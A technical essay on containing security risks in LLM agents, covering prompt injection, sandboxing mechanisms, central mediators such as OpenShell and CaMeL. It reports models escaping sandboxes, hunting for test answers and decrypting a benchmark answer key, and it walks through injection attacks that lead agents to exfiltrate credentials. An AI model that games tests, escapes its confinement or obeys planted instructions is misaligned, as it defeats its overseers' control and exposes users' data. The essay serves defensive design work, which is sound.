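# Design strategies for containing security risks in LLM agents

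## What an agent can do and what can go wrong

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that lets the model act through that text. The model outputs a request to run a command or change a file, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model reads the result and outputs the next request. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on a developer's own computer. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, also does it with email, calendars and online accounts. A wrong command can delete files, and an instruction that a stranger has planted in a document can steer the agent. Engineers try to make models less prone to such failures. They also try to limit the damage when failures happen anyway, which is called containment.

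### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The software that runs the loop is called the harness, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses that word for the layer beneath every Codex product. A harness is ordinary code and need not be tied to one model. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the command-line version of Codex can work with models other than OpenAI's through a common interface.

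Pirch and colleagues wrote out the loop for OpenClaw and its relatives, and coding agents follow much the same steps:

1. An event arrives, usually a message from the user.
2. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored memory, the earlier conversation and the new request.
3. The harness sends this list of messages to the model.
4. The model returns text. If the text contains a tool call, meaning a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, the harness parses it and runs the tool.
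5. The harness appends the tool's output to the list and sends the longer list back to the model.
6. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete, or when the harness reaches its limit on steps.

The model cannot act on the computer directly. The harness runs whatever changes a file or opens a connection, so designers can intervene between the model's request and the action. Step 5 creates a risk because it puts whatever the tool returned, including text that a stranger wrote, into the same list as the user's own request.

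### Whose authority the agent uses

When the harness runs a command, the operating system normally starts a process under the account of the person who launched the agent and applies that person's permissions to it. The agent has no separate account unless somebody creates one. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* starts from the observation that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* explains that one successful attack can therefore do as much harm as a compromised developer machine.

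This arrangement exists to make the agent useful. A coding agent that can't read the project, run the tests or download a package isn't much help, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives this reason for Claude Code's access to the user's files, command line and network. OpenClaw-style agents need even more access. Pirch and colleagues list keys for paying the model provider, credentials for the user's accounts, local files and third-party plugins.

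An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do if it went wrong. Anthropic treats risk as a combination of the blast radius and the likelihood of a failure. It reports that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while wider access and greater capability have increased the potential damage. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but its developers now routinely work with that level of access.

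### A failing test

Suppose a developer opens a coding agent in a repository and asks it to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test, reads the error message and starts opening files that might explain it. An outsider has hidden an instruction in one of those files, telling the agent to send the developer's credentials to an external server. The harness appends the file's contents to the message list, as it does with every file, and calls the model again.

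The model may ignore the instruction and keep working on the test. If it follows the instruction, its next tool calls read a file and open a network connection. These look much like any other calls, and the harness runs them. The operating system permits both because the developer is allowed to read their own credentials and use the internet. The agent may also fix the test, which leaves the developer little reason to look back through the session.

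These risks are realistic. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, discovered a Codex vulnerability that involved instructions injected into AGENTS.md, a file that projects use to direct coding agents.

### Three sources of harm

The hidden instruction is only one way for that session to go wrong. Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by where they start.

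User misuse can be malicious or careless. A user may ask for something harmful, or approve a destructive command without understanding it. In the example, a developer fed up with the failing test might tell the agent to turn off the security check that the test exercises.

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were running on so they could decrypt its answer key. Weaker models are more likely to misread a situation and make mistakes, but stronger models find more ways around restrictions, including ones their designers never thought to write down, so this risk may not shrink as models improve.

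Outside attackers can use prompt injection, and they can also attack the harness and its supporting software by conventional means. NVIDIA's red team spent six months assessing agents that ranged from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. Across frameworks, it repeatedly found the kinds of weaknesses that security teams were fixing long before language models existed, including agents without access control and tools that allowed arbitrary code execution.

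The categories overlap. During an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into launching Claude Code with a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The researcher, acting as the attacker, wrote the prompt, but the user gave it to Claude, so a defence that only scans for hostile documents would have had nothing to inspect.

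### Why models cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that reaches the model and makes it follow an attacker's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that line as an instruction instead of judging it as part of the CV. Injected text can also have no effect, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. Detecting an injection doesn't necessarily reveal whether the attack succeeded.

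The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, in which a database executes text from a source such as a web form as a command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C considers the comparison dangerous because language models have no equivalent separation. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's file are all parts of that sequence.

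Developers label some text as coming from the user and other text as tool output, and they train models to give user text more authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those labels register inside the model. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probes to text whose label and style disagreed. The probes identified text that sounded like a user as user text, even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes showed the least confusion about the source and 70% where they showed the most.

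Better training might narrow that gap. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot guarantee to close it. A model turns each token into a vector, and a given token gets the same vector whether it came from the developer or from a stranger. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one internal representation and must guess whether its source was trusted, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate this observer can achieve is

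error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the trusted and untrusted representations lie as two distributions. It runs from 0, when they are identical and the observer might as well toss a coin, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. Only in the latter case does the error vanish. But instructions and data share a vocabulary ("the", "write", "you"), so they overlap. The rest of the argument is that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify correct behaviour over the endless ways of encoding the same content.

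The theorem is limited because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, instead of deriving it, for the deeper layers, where context has already reshaped the vectors. An error rate above zero can also be very small. Anthropic reports that, on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Whether that is low enough depends on what the agent can access and how often an attacker can try.

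*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary, meaning a barrier that holds even if the model is fully under an attacker's influence. The theorem does not rule out such a barrier outside the model, since it does not cover systems in which separate software decides whether a tool call goes ahead. Pirch and colleagues take this approach and treat the model as a completely untrusted component.

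### Older ideas about untrusted programs

Computer scientists have faced a closely related problem since the 1960s, when time-sharing systems began to put many users on one machine. Several of their ideas also apply to LLM agents.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. A user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler acted with authority from two sources and had no way to specify which to use for each task. The agent in the failing-test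 example is in much the same position, because it has the developer's authority while handling a stranger's request. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the flaw Hardy described can be fixed, while the risk from a language model can only be reduced.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but the check lapsed whenever the operating system's supervisor acted on the user's behalf.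 If the supervisor is instead treated as the monitor, the monitor has between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

That second reading depends on what engineers now call the trusted computing base, the parts of a system whose failure would break its security. Anderson's rule was that any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. Under this rule, an agent's trusted computing base includes the harness if the harness decides which tool calls run. It also includes the model if safety depends on the model refusing a bad instruction, which is a problem because nobody can analyse and test a large language model completely.

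*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues for applying such principles to agents. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up and maintenance. Least privilege gives each program only the access its job needs; an agent fixing a test, for example, rarely needs the developer's credentials. Default denial, which Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, means that the system refuses whatever has not been explicitly permitted. An allowlist works this way, while a denylist names what to refuse and permits the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred default denial because a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, which somebody then complains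 about, while a mistake in a rule that forbids tends to let something through and may go unnoticed.

### Three strategies for containment

Confinement uses the operating system, a container or a virtual machine to limit what the agent's processes can reach. In the example, confinement acts last, after the model has followed the hidden instruction and the harness has started the command. The environment where the command runs may not contain the credentials file, or it may block egress (outbound network traffic) to the outside server.

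Central mediation sends every action through one component, which allows or refuses each of the model's tool calls before it runs. Here, the component receives a request to send data to a server unrelated to the developer's task, checks the request against its policy and refuses it.

An attack surface is a route by which an attacker can influence the agent or access what the agent can access. A per-surface check is a rule, scanner, classifier or approval prompt that covers one such route. In the example, a scanner may flag the file before its text enters the model's context, a rule may block the file-reading tool from opening credentials, and an approval prompt may hold the outgoing connection until the developer approves it. Each check covers only its own route, which someone must have anticipated.

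## Confining the agent with the operating system

Suppose the model in the failing-test example follows the hidden instruction. It issues commands to read the credentials file and then connect to the stranger's server, and the harness runs both. Under confinement, the operating system checks whether the process may open that file or reach that address, and denies access to both. The check doesn't use the model's text, so the result is the same whether the request began with a planted instruction, a careless user or a shortcut the model came up with.

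This independence is the main argument for confinement. The *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, which covers Nous Research's personal assistant, states, "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." Approval prompts, pattern scanners and tool allowlists inside the agent's own process all depend on judging a string that an attacker may have shaped, so Nous Research classes them as heuristics, useful for catching accidents.

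After the internal exercise in which Claude Code leaked a colleague's cloud credentials, Anthropic similarly concluded that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials folder out of reach. Firm limits on the environment also let people supervise the agent less. Anthropic publishes a container setup for Claude Code so that developers can leave the agent running without approving each action.

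Confinement depends on somebody having denied the right things and on the barrier working. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to test completely, but the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. Confinement mechanisms differ largely in how much of the host's kernel they expose to the agent's commands.

### Restricting a process on the host's own kernel

The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. To open a file or a network connection, an ordinary program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The lightest forms of confinement configure the host's kernel to refuse some of those calls, or to handle them differently for one process.

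Landlock, a Linux feature, restricts what a process can reach. The process gives the kernel a list of folders it may read or write, and the kernel enforces that list on the process and every program it starts. This doesn't require administrator rights. Later versions of Landlock also cover TCP ports and some channels between processes (Wang and Zheng, *Sandlock*, 2026). A hijacked command can't loosen the restrictions, which last for the life of the process, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an article about a sandboxing tool built on Landlock.

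Seccomp filters system calls by their number and raw arguments. It cannot follow a pointer to read the file name a program has passed, so it is poorly suited to protecting a particular file. It is more useful for blocking kernel features that the agent's commands never need, which also keeps attackers from exploiting bugs in those features.

Namespaces change what a process can see. Pirch and colleagues list namespaces for running processes, the network, mounted file systems, user identities, communication between processes and the host name. If a designer leaves the credentials folder out of a process's mount namespace, the path doesn't exist for that process. A new network namespace has no link to the outside until someone adds one. A companion feature, control groups (cgroups), limits memory and processor time.

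Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that runs a single command inside separate namespaces. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes how Codex uses it. Codex mounts the whole file system read-only, adds the folders where the command may write, and gives the command its own network, user and process namespaces. It keeps Landlock as a fallback. Under this setup, the command cannot alter the developer's credentials but can still read them, so a designer who wants to hide them needs a further rule.

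On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt. Codex starts the command through the system program `sandbox-exec`, with a profile of allow and deny rules that the kernel enforces. On Windows, Codex uses processes with restricted access tokens and file permissions.

These mechanisms start quickly and let the agent use the tools already on the developer's machine. However, the agent's commands still call the host's kernel directly, so one suitable kernel bug can defeat the whole policy. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, nevertheless does not rank Seatbelt strictly below a virtual machine, because the ranking depends on the threat model and the implementation, and leaves the comparison to a separate study.

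### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container bundles a program with its own file tree and runs the bundle inside namespaces and cgroups. From inside it looks like a separate computer, but the programs in it make their system calls to the host's kernel. (On a Mac, a Linux container needs a Linux kernel, so tools such as Docker Desktop run it inside a virtual machine, and that machine's kernel is the one it shares.)

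gVisor puts an imitation kernel between the container and the host's kernel. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and handles them with its own versions of Linux networking, file systems and memory management. Docker explains that the Sentry calls the host's kernel only when it must, for instance to read a disk, and can make only a heavily filtered set of requests. Pillar Security, a security vendor, points out that this design makes a bug in the Sentry matter a great deal.

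A virtual machine has its own kernel. The processor's virtualization features keep this guest kernel apart from the host, and a program called the virtual machine monitor supplies it with simulated disks and network cards. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to break through the monitor to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with few devices and a small kernel. The best-known example is Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its Lambda and Fargate cloud services.

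In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured five sandbox products on one Linux server, each with its default settings. They ran the same Python workload in every sandbox and counted the different kinds of system call that reached the host. They also ran 28 probes for host details that the sandbox should have hidden, such as the processor model or disk serial numbers.

| Mechanism | Kernel that the agent's commands use | Kinds of system call reaching the host | Host details exposed |
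|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock, seccomp, bubblewrap, Seatbelt | The host's | – | – |
| Container (Daytona) | The host's | 62 | 10 |
| gVisor | The Sentry, running on the host's kernel | 41 | 2 |
| MicroVM (Arrakis, E2B, Microsandbox) | Its own | 8, 13 and 25 | 1, 0 and 0 |

The container showed the same kernel version as the host because the two shared a kernel. Any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger therefore also applies inside the container, unless the host's kernel has been patched against it.

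Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested how many of 14 kernel features that earlier attacks had relied on could be reached by a program in each sandbox. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B (which uses Firecracker), 11 in both Daytona's container and Microsandbox, and 12 in Arrakis, although Arrakis is a microVM. I would not conclude from this count that Arrakis is less secure than a container, because reaching a feature is not the same as exploiting it, and in a microVM many requests for these features go to the guest's kernel.

 

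A sandbox's security depends on its settings as well as its architecture. Daytona starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which disables Docker's default seccomp filter, and Microsandbox leaves such extra hardening to the operator. Even a separate kernel does not guarantee containment, because a capable agent can look for flaws in whatever surrounds it. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent system that found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox, reached the internet and inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

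### Which parts of the agent go inside

A strong sandbox protects nothing from code that runs outside it. Nous Research's policy distinguishes two postures on this point.

The narrower one is terminal-backend isolation. Hermes Agent normally runs shell commands directly on the host, but an operator can send them to a container, a cloud sandbox or a remote machine. The tools for reading, writing and patching files go the same way, because Nous Research built them on top of the shell. Everything else stays in or beside the agent's own Python process on the host:

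- the code-execution tool, which Hermes Agent starts as a separate process on the host;
- local servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data;
- plugins, which load into the agent's process with all its privileges;
- hooks, which are pieces of code that run at set points in the agent's work;
- skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code, and which can run Python as soon as the agent loads them.

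Hermes Agent strips credentials from the environment it passes to some of these components. That reduces casual leaks, but a plugin or skill inside the process can still read any key the agent holds in memory.

The wider approach, whole-process wrapping, runs the agent and everything it starts inside one sandbox, so every item on the list faces the same limits on files and network access. Operators can use the project's own Docker image or NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox, which also applies central policies to network and model traffic.

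Nous Research considers the narrower posture suitable when the operator is worried about destructive commands or unwanted file changes and trusts everything else. For an agent that reads the open web, incoming email or messages from several people, it supports only the wider posture. Its user guide, *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine*, is less clear. The guide describes an isolated terminal backend as the boundary designed for containment, and its suggested cautious configuration runs only the terminal in Docker. A user who follows the guide and then connects the agent to an inbox is running a setup that the security policy doesn't support.

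Other projects also differ in how much they sandbox. Pirch and colleagues report that IronClaw, a relative of OpenClaw, runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox (a restricted runtime for portable code) when the agent calls them directly, but not when it calls them through an MCP server. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, which avoids most such gaps. The developers of Pi, a coding agent, built no sandbox. *Harness Engineering* quotes their explanation that a partial sandbox inside the process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary."

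Leaving the agent outside the sandbox can still be reasonable. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released three prototypes that keep Claude Code, Codex or Pi on the host machine but run its commands in a Linux sandbox with access only to chosen folders and network hosts. One prototype uses WebAssembly, one uses Apple's containers and one uses the QEMU virtual machine. Willison wanted a safer way to try small local models, whose mistaken commands are as much of a concern as attacks. The same sandbox can also serve several agents.

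### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic has shipped three arrangements for three kinds of user, and the choice of sandbox followed from what each product has to reach.

The chat service claude.ai uses a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers to run the code that Claude writes. Each session gets its own temporary file system. None of this code runs on the user's computer, so the container mainly serves to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and isolate customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files.

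Claude Code needs those files. At launch it could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic assumed that developers could judge such requests, but within weeks it saw them paying less attention as the requests piled up. It then added a local sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands in the sandbox can read files and write within the workspace but have no network access by default.

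Permission prompts fell by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. The drop may still help security indirectly, since developers who see fewer prompts have more reason to read each one. A weakness remains in the process outside the sandbox that decides whether to confine each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run something without confinement.

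Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands, so it relies on a virtual machine whose limits do not depend on anyone's approval. On the host, the virtual machine can access only the workspace folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. Credentials stay in the host's keychain. Users can mount a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without permission to delete. Two of the six isolation mechanisms are outside the guest kernel, so they would still work if Claude gained full control of the guest.

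The first version of Cowork also ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine, so no process outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution inside, and it judges the loss of security to be minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. That seems fair for the loop, which is Anthropic's own software. Local MCP servers also moved to the host, partly because some need to communicate with programs there. These servers are third-party software, and Nous Research lists them among the things that terminal isolation fails to confine. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

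### Sandlock

Starting a container can take a few hundred milliseconds. This delay is negligible for a web server that runs for weeks, but it can add up for a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, an open-source Linux sandbox, for such workloads. It needs no administrator rights, container image or separate kernel.

Sandlock makes some decisions before a command starts and others while it runs, depending on when the necessary information is available. The folders that a command may read are known in advance, so Sandlock specifies them in a Landlock restriction, which the kernel enforces without further help. Seccomp blocks the system calls that no command should make. When a decision depends on what the command does, such as which server it tries to contact, seccomp pauses the call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process that allows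 the call, refuses it or carries it out on the command's behalf. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

The supervisor has to prevent a long-known attack in which a program presents a permitted address, waits for the check, and then changes the address in memory before the kernel reads it again. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection itself. It also looks up each permitted host name at the start and keeps the result, so an attacker cannot redirect the name later.

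The program that embeds Sandlock can tighten the rules during a run. For example, an agent may need the network to install packages but not to run tests, so the program can revoke access when the tests begin. Developers can also chain commands with different permissions, so that one stage reads private data without a network connection and passes only its output to the next. Wang and Zheng warn that this output may still carry malicious text.

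On a laptop-class workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. The Redis database handled 75,200 writes a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the noise, while under Docker it ran at about 76% of the unconfined speed. Supervising network traffic slowed a short exchange from 20 microseconds to 55, a negligible delay for an agent that waits a second for a model's reply.

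The speed results are convincing for this workload, though Redis is a long-running server and start-up time is more relevant to coding agents. The security evidence is weaker. Sandlock correctly permitted or refused an action in all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, but these tested whether it follows its stated rules, not whether it can withstand a determined attempt to escape. Sandlock is about 7,000 lines of code, which a reviewer could read, but its security also depends on the host's kernel and the agent's runtime. Wang and Zheng recommend using a microVM when mutually hostile users share a machine.

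### Ready-made sandboxes

Developers no longer have to assemble these parts themselves. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all now have a built-in sandbox. Separate tools are meant to give any agent the same protection. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published by Kudelski Security on 23 November, compares four of them: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell.

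The four tools differ first in the kernels they use. Nono uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, so its commands run on the host's kernel. OpenShell also uses Landlock, along with seccomp, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026). Sekaran and Selajev's *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* describes Docker Sandboxes as microVMs rather than ordinary containers, each with its own kernel and private copy of Docker's engine. microsandbox also gives each sandbox its own kernel.

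The sandboxes also handle credentials differently, and a separate kernel does not protect them. As Help Net Security points out, an agent inside a container or microVM still holds every key it was given. Nono's developers responded by adding a feature that gives each tool call its own narrow authority. Docker Sandboxes keep the real credentials in a proxy outside the virtual machine (INNOQ, 2026). INNOQ, a software consultancy, considers this combination strong enough that running an agent without approval prompts is largely safe, but notes that the product is young and still changing.

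For *AI Insight #5*, TNG Technology Consulting tested four sandboxes: Claude Code's, nono and two of its own. The firm built a fake application with a file full of API keys and tried six kinds of attack. None of the sandboxes blocked every attack, but all did better than no sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Most respondents came from Prasakis's own professional and university circles, so the true share could be quite different.

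### The failing test inside a sandbox

In the example of the developer with the failing test, the harness could run each command through bubblewrap, configured so that the command can write to the project folder and read the system's programs and libraries. The rest of the developer's home folder would be absent from the sandbox, and the network namespace would have no link to the outside.

The agent runs the test and opens the file with the hidden instruction. The sandbox permits this because the file belongs to the project, and the model follows the instruction. Its next command tries to read the credentials and gets an error because that file doesn't exist inside the sandbox. The command after that tries to contact the stranger's server and fails because there is no route to it. The harness adds both errors to the message list. The model may return to the test or try another way to follow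 the instruction, but every further command runs under the same limits.

Either restriction alone would have stopped this theft, but there is good reason to use both. Claude Code's default rules allow reading and deny network access, so the first command would succeed. The credentials would enter the message list and be sent to the model provider with the next request. They would not reach the stranger, but a tool outside the sandbox, such as a local MCP server, might later send them elsewhere.

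The sandbox can block all network access here because the harness runs outside it and contacts the model from there. If the developer put the whole agent in the sandbox, the sandbox would have to allow connections to the model provider, and an attacker can sometimes send data out through a permitted address. A test that downloads a package would need another permitted address.

The project folder must stay writable so the agent can fix the test. A different hidden instruction might cause the agent to make a small harmful change to the code, and the sandbox would allow it like any other edit. If the developer accepts the change and later runs the project outside the sandbox, that code runs with the developer's full authority.

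## Sending every action through one mediating component

When an agent sends an email, the kernel handles an encrypted connection to a mail provider, which looks the same whether the message goes to a colleague or a stranger. A component that receives the tool call can check the recipient and the attachment, so it can enforce rules that nobody could write in terms of system calls, such as "send private documents only to people who already have access to them".

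Sending every action through one such component also makes administration easier, because a security team has one place to write the policy and one place to check what happened. NVIDIA makes this case for OpenShell, whose policy engine covers files, the network and processes, accepts policy changes while the agent is running, and records every decision to allow or deny. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) adds that a container by itself leaves a hijacked agent free to use everything mounted inside it.

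Operating systems already work this way at the level of system calls. Pirch and colleagues note that on Unix-like systems almost every attempt to read stored data goes through one call, `read`. Agents lack a comparable interface, since one skill may read a file with `cat` and another with `grep`. Pirch and colleagues recommend narrow interfaces for the most important operations, such as writing files, using the network and using credentials.

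### Agents with only one tool

Mini-SWE-Agent, a research coding agent of about 100 lines, gives the model one tool, which runs shell commands. According to *Harness Engineering*, its only safety controls are limits on cost and steps. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 coding agents and found between 0 and 37 tools in each. Every agent that let the model act on its own could read, search, edit and execute code. Mini-SWE-Agent does all of this through the shell. Its self-reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real GitHub issues, are in the same range as those of far larger harnesses.

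A single tool gives the designer one obvious place for a check, but the designer still has to add it. Mini-SWE-Agent passes the command to the shell and returns the output, and nothing in between can refuse the command. A mediator works just as well in front of many tools, such as Claude Code's 43, each of which has typed arguments.

A mediator placed in front of a shell checks every command before it starts. Mediation is still incomplete in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because the mediator does not check the files, processes and connections that a running command opens. It receives only the command's text, which is itself a program, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. For example, the effects of a short command that runs a project's tests depend on every test file, the build settings and which programs are installed under the names it uses. Someone can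 change those effects by editing a test, without changing the command. Hegelich and colleagues also point out that some ordinary utilities accept options that start other programs, so even a list of approved programs restricts commands less than it appears to.

Typed tool calls are easier for the mediator to judge than shell commands. A call to write a file includes the path and the contents, so the mediator can resolve the path and check whether it falls inside the permitted folder. But someone has to define each operation in advance, and coding agents need a shell largely for operations that nobody has defined. OpenShell avoids this problem by ignoring the command's text and checking any connection the command tries to open.

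### OpenShell's supervisor

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe how OpenShell handles a connection:

1. The user gives the gateway, OpenShell's control program, a policy and the credentials that the agent may use.
2. A component called the compute driver starts the sandbox and a supervisor separately, for example in two containers. It blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.
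3. Inside the sandbox, a small process called the broker runs the agent as its child. When the agent tries to open a connection, the broker intercepts the system call and forwards it to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor compares the request with the policy. If the policy permits it, the supervisor adds any credential it needs, opens the real connection and passes the data back and forth.

The broker also uses Landlock to limit which files the agent can reach. For network requests, according to *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (Red Hat, 2026), the supervisor's proxy can check the destination, the port, the program making the request and, if the policy requires it, the HTTP method and path. The proxy refuses anything that no rule allows. A coding agent that uses a model on a local server might need only one rule, for that model's address and port.

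The supervisor makes its decision when a program tries to connect, so the decision doesn't depend on how the model worded the command or how many programs the command started first. Because the supervisor also checks which program is calling, a policy can let the package manager reach the package index while refusing the same address to an unknown script. However, the supervisor cannot determine the purpose of a connection, so a stolen key can go to the same permitted address, by the same method, as a bug report.

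The supervisor's safety depends on where it runs. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor inside every sandbox that launches the agent as a restricted child process, while Abdollahi and colleagues describe the supervisor and agent in separate runtimes. Red Hat warns that OpenShell's proxy and supervisor share a kernel with the agent's workload, so an attacker with a suitable kernel bug could corrupt the mediator, not just bypass it. Moving the supervisor into a second container on the same host would not remove that risk.

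### IronClaw's tool runtime

IronClaw is a reimplementation of the OpenClaw idea in Rust, with security as its main goal. It mediates actions at the level of the individual tool by running tools as WebAssembly modules, which cannot make system calls. A module can compute on its own memory, but to open a file or fetch a web page it must call a function provided by the harness, which can refuse the request.

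According to Pirch and colleagues, the harness gives tools access to files in the workspace only and limits their web requests to an allowlist of URLs. It also has four permissions, which cover actions such as reading workspace files and calling other tools.

This arrangement allows different limits for different tools, which a single sandbox around the whole agent does not. A weather tool doesn't need to read private email, and a summarizing tool rarely needs the network. Four permissions are too coarse to express much of this, and Pirch and colleagues expect finer controls as agents mature. They also expect users to tire of permission prompts and grant more access than a tool needs, as has happened with phone apps.

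### CaMeL

CaMeL tracks where an action's contents came from, information that OpenShell and IronClaw lack when they evaluate an action. It builds on the design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which divides the work between a privileged model that plans the actions and never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

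Researchers at Google DeepMind built a working system based on this idea in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that there had been "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection over the previous two and a half years and that their paper "finally bucks that trend".

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with a small task. The agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send a message about a meeting at 3pm.

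1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It reads the channel and stores the messages in a variable, whose contents the privileged model never receives.
3. The interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model, which must return an email address.
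4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision with a reason. TechSpot reports that the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm an action.

An instruction planted in the channel cannot add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before anything read the channel. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow a plan determined by trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the program runs, but every branch was already in the plan.

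The planted text can still change the data. It might get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the message there. The tags let a policy catch this by refusing any recipient that came from an untrusted source, but in this task the policy would also refuse Bob's real address, since both addresses come from the same channel. The interpreter can't tell them apart, so someone has to confirm the address or keep a trusted list of contacts.

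*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models agents like CaMeL in a small formal language and proves that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. The proof assumes the labels are correct, so the guarantee does not hold if one is wrong.

### CaMeL's results and the replies to it

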